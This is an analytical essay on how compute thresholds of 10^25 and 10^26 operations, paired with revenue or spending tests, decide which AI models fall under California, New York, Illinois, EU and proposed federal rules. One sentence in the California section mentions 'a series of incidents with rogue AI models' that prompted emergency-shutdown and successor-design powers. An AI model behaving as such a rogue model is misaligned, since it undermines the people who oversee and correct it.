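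In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pre-training loss as one basis for common limits on AI development. He valued it because it sums up broad ability in one number and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Heim and Koessler had ranked it as hard to game. Kaplan disagrees with that ranking because customers do not buy a model for its pre-training loss. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of the run, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss with little or no harm to the finished product. A limit on loss might also push companies towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

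A developer reporting effective compute might state that its model was equivalent to GPT-4 trained with four times the compute, judged by loss on a given text. The result has the weaknesses of the chosen performance measure. Loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds, and if the measure is instead a set of capability tests, the regulator could use the test results directly. Heim and Koessler recommended effective compute for companies' internal use but not yet for regulation.

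The number of users is a good guide to how much harm a faulty model might do, and a company can't easily hide millions of customers. But it doesn't work for models used only inside the company. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model, the company's most capable, scored 186.3, against 179.4 for the best model on sale. It would rank last by number of customers because the company has deployed it only internally.

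A threshold based on developer spending would have covered Anthropic in 2026 whatever the size of its training runs. It would also exclude most small companies, which a low compute threshold might include. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected to a bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A spending test could address that objection, and some later laws do consider a company's size. But it would not cover a small company that cheaply distils a dangerous model from a larger one. And because it identifies companies rather than models, the regulator would still have to find out which of a company's models to examine.

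## How later laws copied, lowered or replaced the numbers

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after President Biden's order ended, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all put it into state law. The European Union kept 10^25 and added smaller figures for other purposes. Later legislators knew more than the 2023 drafters about which models the numbers covered and what it cost to reach them, so their changes are evidence of what they thought the numbers did.

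### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, adopted the compute threshold in Biden's executive order while the order was still in force. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS comparison of frontier AI rules.

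The quoted phrase also appears in Biden's order, which is almost certainly the source of the number. California added the cost test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee responded to fears that the bill would hurt start-ups by stressing in its analysis that the $100 million was "baked into the definition" and that only the legislature could change it.

The compute thresholds were easier to change than the dollar amounts. Under the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency could replace the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, while the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation. Legislators evidently expected the right amount of compute to change, but not the kind of company they wanted to exempt.

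The compute and cost tests did not match exactly. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26, so the cost test was already slightly harder to meet. If prices have followed the trend they cite, the same money now buys about 2.9 × 10^26. At that price, a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have exceeded the compute threshold but cost too little to be covered by the law.

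The bill also covered versions of large models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That much compute cost about $21 million in 2024, so the operation count would at first have been the stricter test. By late 2026 the cost would have fallen to about $10.5 million, and the dollar test would soon have become stricter. As computation gets cheaper, a law that requires a model to pass both tests gradually becomes a cost rule.

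Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. These objections apply to any threshold based on size, whatever the number. A year later he signed a law that used the same compute threshold.

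### SB 53 separates the model from the company

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), described compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, but generally best used in combination with other measures. The Institute for Law & AI praised the draft report for recognising that different policies merit different criteria for which models to include.

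The result was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a full framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

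Lawmakers added the revenue test late, in July 2025, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) set it at $100 million to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". By September, lawmakers had raised it to $500 million. According to the committee's later analysis, this was one of several changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Lawmakers also removed independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered, but they left the compute threshold unchanged.

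Another change, which got less attention but may matter more, concerned which models the law covers. The July version, as the committee summarised it, defined catastrophic risk by what a large developer's "foundation model" might do. The final text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to a "frontier model" instead, so the duties apply to a model only if it exceeds 10^26 operations. If a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a better one with 8 × 10^25, it remains a frontier developer but does not have to publish a report on the better model. This case is realistic, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

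The act directs officials to keep its definitions up to date so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier" and "large developer" applies to "well-resourced" ones. The operation count is meant to identify advanced models, and the revenue figure to identify rich companies. Neither is meant to mark the point where danger begins, although the law firm Davis Polk reads the compute threshold as a proxy for a model's sophistication "and therefore its risk". The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

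SB 53 is clearer than Biden's order about what to count. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This wording could have covered a start-up that modifies someone else's very large model, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations.

### New York and Illinois follow California

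New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. It resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute.

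The original act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause. Covering distillation was sensible, but the figure was probably too high. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student model on 4 billion tokens of a teacher model's output takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, which cost about $540 at 2024 prices. Even with the student's own pre-training included, the cost might not have reached $5 million.

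Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments were introduced on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced much of the act's text with California's. A company now counts as large based on its revenue rather than its spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the changes could make it easier for big developers to comply in several states at once.

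Illinois copied the same design in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law's thresholds are 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended act. Capitol News Illinois describes it as part of a push by the states to build a national framework while Congress does nothing.

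The public explanations for these laws contain no new technical reason for 10^26. California's committee explained the money tests, while New York and Illinois wanted to match California. The three states' agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, because they did not arrive at it independently. It is better evidence that lawmakers valued having one definition. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues for a shared definition and warns that if five or ten more states write their own, developers will have to follow a dozen different sets of rules. The drawback of sharing this definition is that a frontier model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations now falls outside all three laws.

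### California reviews its own definition

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department took comments from companies, academics and others until the end of May 2026. In August 2026 the state's register for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, had none on file. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treated the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing the law.

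The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Heim and Koessler claimed almost the same advantages for compute in 2024, and capability tests have none of them. These criteria are therefore reasons to keep an operation count. But the department must also ensure that the definition covers frontier models, and a threshold of 10^26 no longer does so reliably. A lower count, such as 10^25, would partly meet both requirements. The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to make.

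The law also requires the department to adopt any federal definition consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress chose a different threshold, California would probably move towards it, and New York and Illinois would have the same reason to follow as before.

Meanwhile, Newsom had started a separate review with a much wider scope. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI models, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarised them as including independent testing throughout training and deployment, power for the state to order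 an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The summary applies the new baseline standards to "all AI companies" and mentions neither 10^26 operations nor $500 million in revenue. Taken literally, that would include a two-person start-up, so a bill would presumably need a way to separate minor duties from serious ones. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

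### Europe adds smaller numbers

The AI Act placed basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, but it did not specify exactly which models were general-purpose or how much someone had to change a model to become its provider. The European Commission answered both questions with operation counts in its July 2025 guidelines, which also explain how to estimate training compute.

For the basic duties, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier version, on which the Commission consulted that spring, had suggested 10^22. The Commission explained the final figure as roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens:

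6 × (1 × 10^9) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 10^23

The Commission's figure of 10^23 operations is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that does nothing but transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The American order happened to use the same figure for biological models, but to look for danger in a narrow field rather than to identify models with broad abilities.

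The Commission set a proportional threshold for modified models. A company that changes someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

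The same start-up can therefore have a different legal status in the EU and California. Suppose it uses 5 × 10^25 operations to improve a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26. That is more than a third of the original total (4 × 10^25), so in the EU the start-up becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. In California it isn't a frontier developer, because its own work used only half of the 10^26 threshold.

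The Commission wanted the rule to cover only modifications that significantly alter a model's abilities or risks, and expected few to qualify at first. But DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using reinforcement learning that took about 5% of V3's training time. Another company doing the same work would have stayed far below the one-third threshold, even though R1 was much better at mathematics than V3. The threshold is easy to apply, but it seems a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's abilities.

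### The campaign to raise 10^25

Some European governments wanted to change the main threshold before its duties took effect on 2 August 2025. In January, France asked the Commission to update it by that date, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). Germany also wanted a higher number.

They wanted to reduce the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that July in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Mistral, France's best-known developer, stood to gain from a higher threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large took just over 10^25 operations. The burden on companies is a reason to spare them some paperwork, but it does not show that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is safer now than in 2023. Such a model is probably more capable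 now because training methods have improved.

Independent experts supported a revision too, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired one of the groups drafting the Act's code of practice. Bengio and others also called for a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows a provider to argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted a more workable procedure. Their position differs from that of France and Germany, because the exact number matters less if a good rebuttal procedure can exempt harmless models above the threshold while keeping dangerous ones in the class.

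The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law, although the Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within a few months. In mid-2025 the Commission planned to brief governments that September, and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. An internal note from early 2026, described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The Commission would use those criteria to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so for now the Act depends more on the operation count than its drafters intended.

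By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a new number. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between updating the law to keep up with the technology and keeping it predictable for companies, since providers had already planned around 10^25 and enforcement was four months away. The Commission kept the threshold when enforcement began in August, and no change has become public since.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Anthropic would benefit along with European companies, because most of Anthropic's recent models would fall below it.

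### Anthropic, Sacks and a federal 10^25

In June 2026, while France and Germany were calling 10^25 too low, Anthropic recommended that Congress pass a federal law covering models at or above 10^25 operations, but only those of large developers. The company wanted to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

The proposal was part of an argument over who should regulate AI. President Trump had urged Congress to override state AI laws. Anthropic asked Congress not to do this unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Even then, Anthropic wanted states to keep the power to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.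 A federal law that replaced the state laws but kept the 10^26 threshold would have the same gap.

David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, and he is right that compute is getting cheaper. On the trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of that size now costs about $3.5 million, which thousands of companies could pay. But if the law imposes duties only on large developers, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have none, whatever the size of the model it trained.

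The objection would still have some force if the definition of a large developer never changed. A company can grow past a fixed revenue figure by selling ordinary software, and then even a modest model would bring it under the law. Congress could adjust the figure regularly or count only what a company spends on AI. It could also make the duties at 10^25 light and reserve the expensive ones for models that do badly in tests.

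Sacks had been suspicious of Anthropic long before it proposed this number. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the harm state laws did to start-ups. Those laws used 10^26, so his complaint about small companies did not begin with the lower threshold, and returning to 10^26 might not satisfy him.

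### Rules without an operation count

The operation count has changed less than the tests around it:

| Rule or proposal | Operations | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, original (New York) | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Amended before taking effect |
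| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | 10^25 | Large developers only | Proposal |
| HB 4668 (Michigan) | None | $100 million spent in a year and $5 million on one model | Bill |
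| Trump's order of June 2026 | None | Ability in cyber tests | Voluntary |

Every American rule in the table that counts operations also has a test based on money or size. Legislators would not have needed this second test if they had thought, as *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested in 2023, that 10^26 operations alone identified the companies able to bear the duties. They used the dollar figures to protect small companies, so the operation count only had to identify advanced models. Only Anthropic's proposal lowers the count to suit that narrower purpose.

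Michigan's bill bases its threshold on spending instead of compute, according to the Reason Foundation. It would cover a model that cost $5 million if the company had spent $100 million in total. Five million dollars bought about 7 × 10^24 operations in 2024 and would buy about 1.4 × 10^25 now. Both figures are close to the European threshold, so the bill would cover much smaller models than California's law does. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article published by the law firm Cravath, lists other ways to choose which models to regulate, including benchmark results, number of users and the purposes people deploy them for.

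Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to cooperate voluntarily and selects models by their performance on tests of cyberattack skills, regardless of how much compute went into them. These tests match the concern about hacking in Biden's written definition much more closely than the 10^26 threshold did, but a company can't apply them before training a model.

On 12 June, according to LawAI, the administration went further and used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, because of concern about the cyber abilities of its Mythos class of models. The model was already on sale, and Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreigners, so the order effectively required it to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. LawAI called this use of export controls a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework.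 Its account does not give the amount of compute used to train Fable 5 as a reason for the decision.
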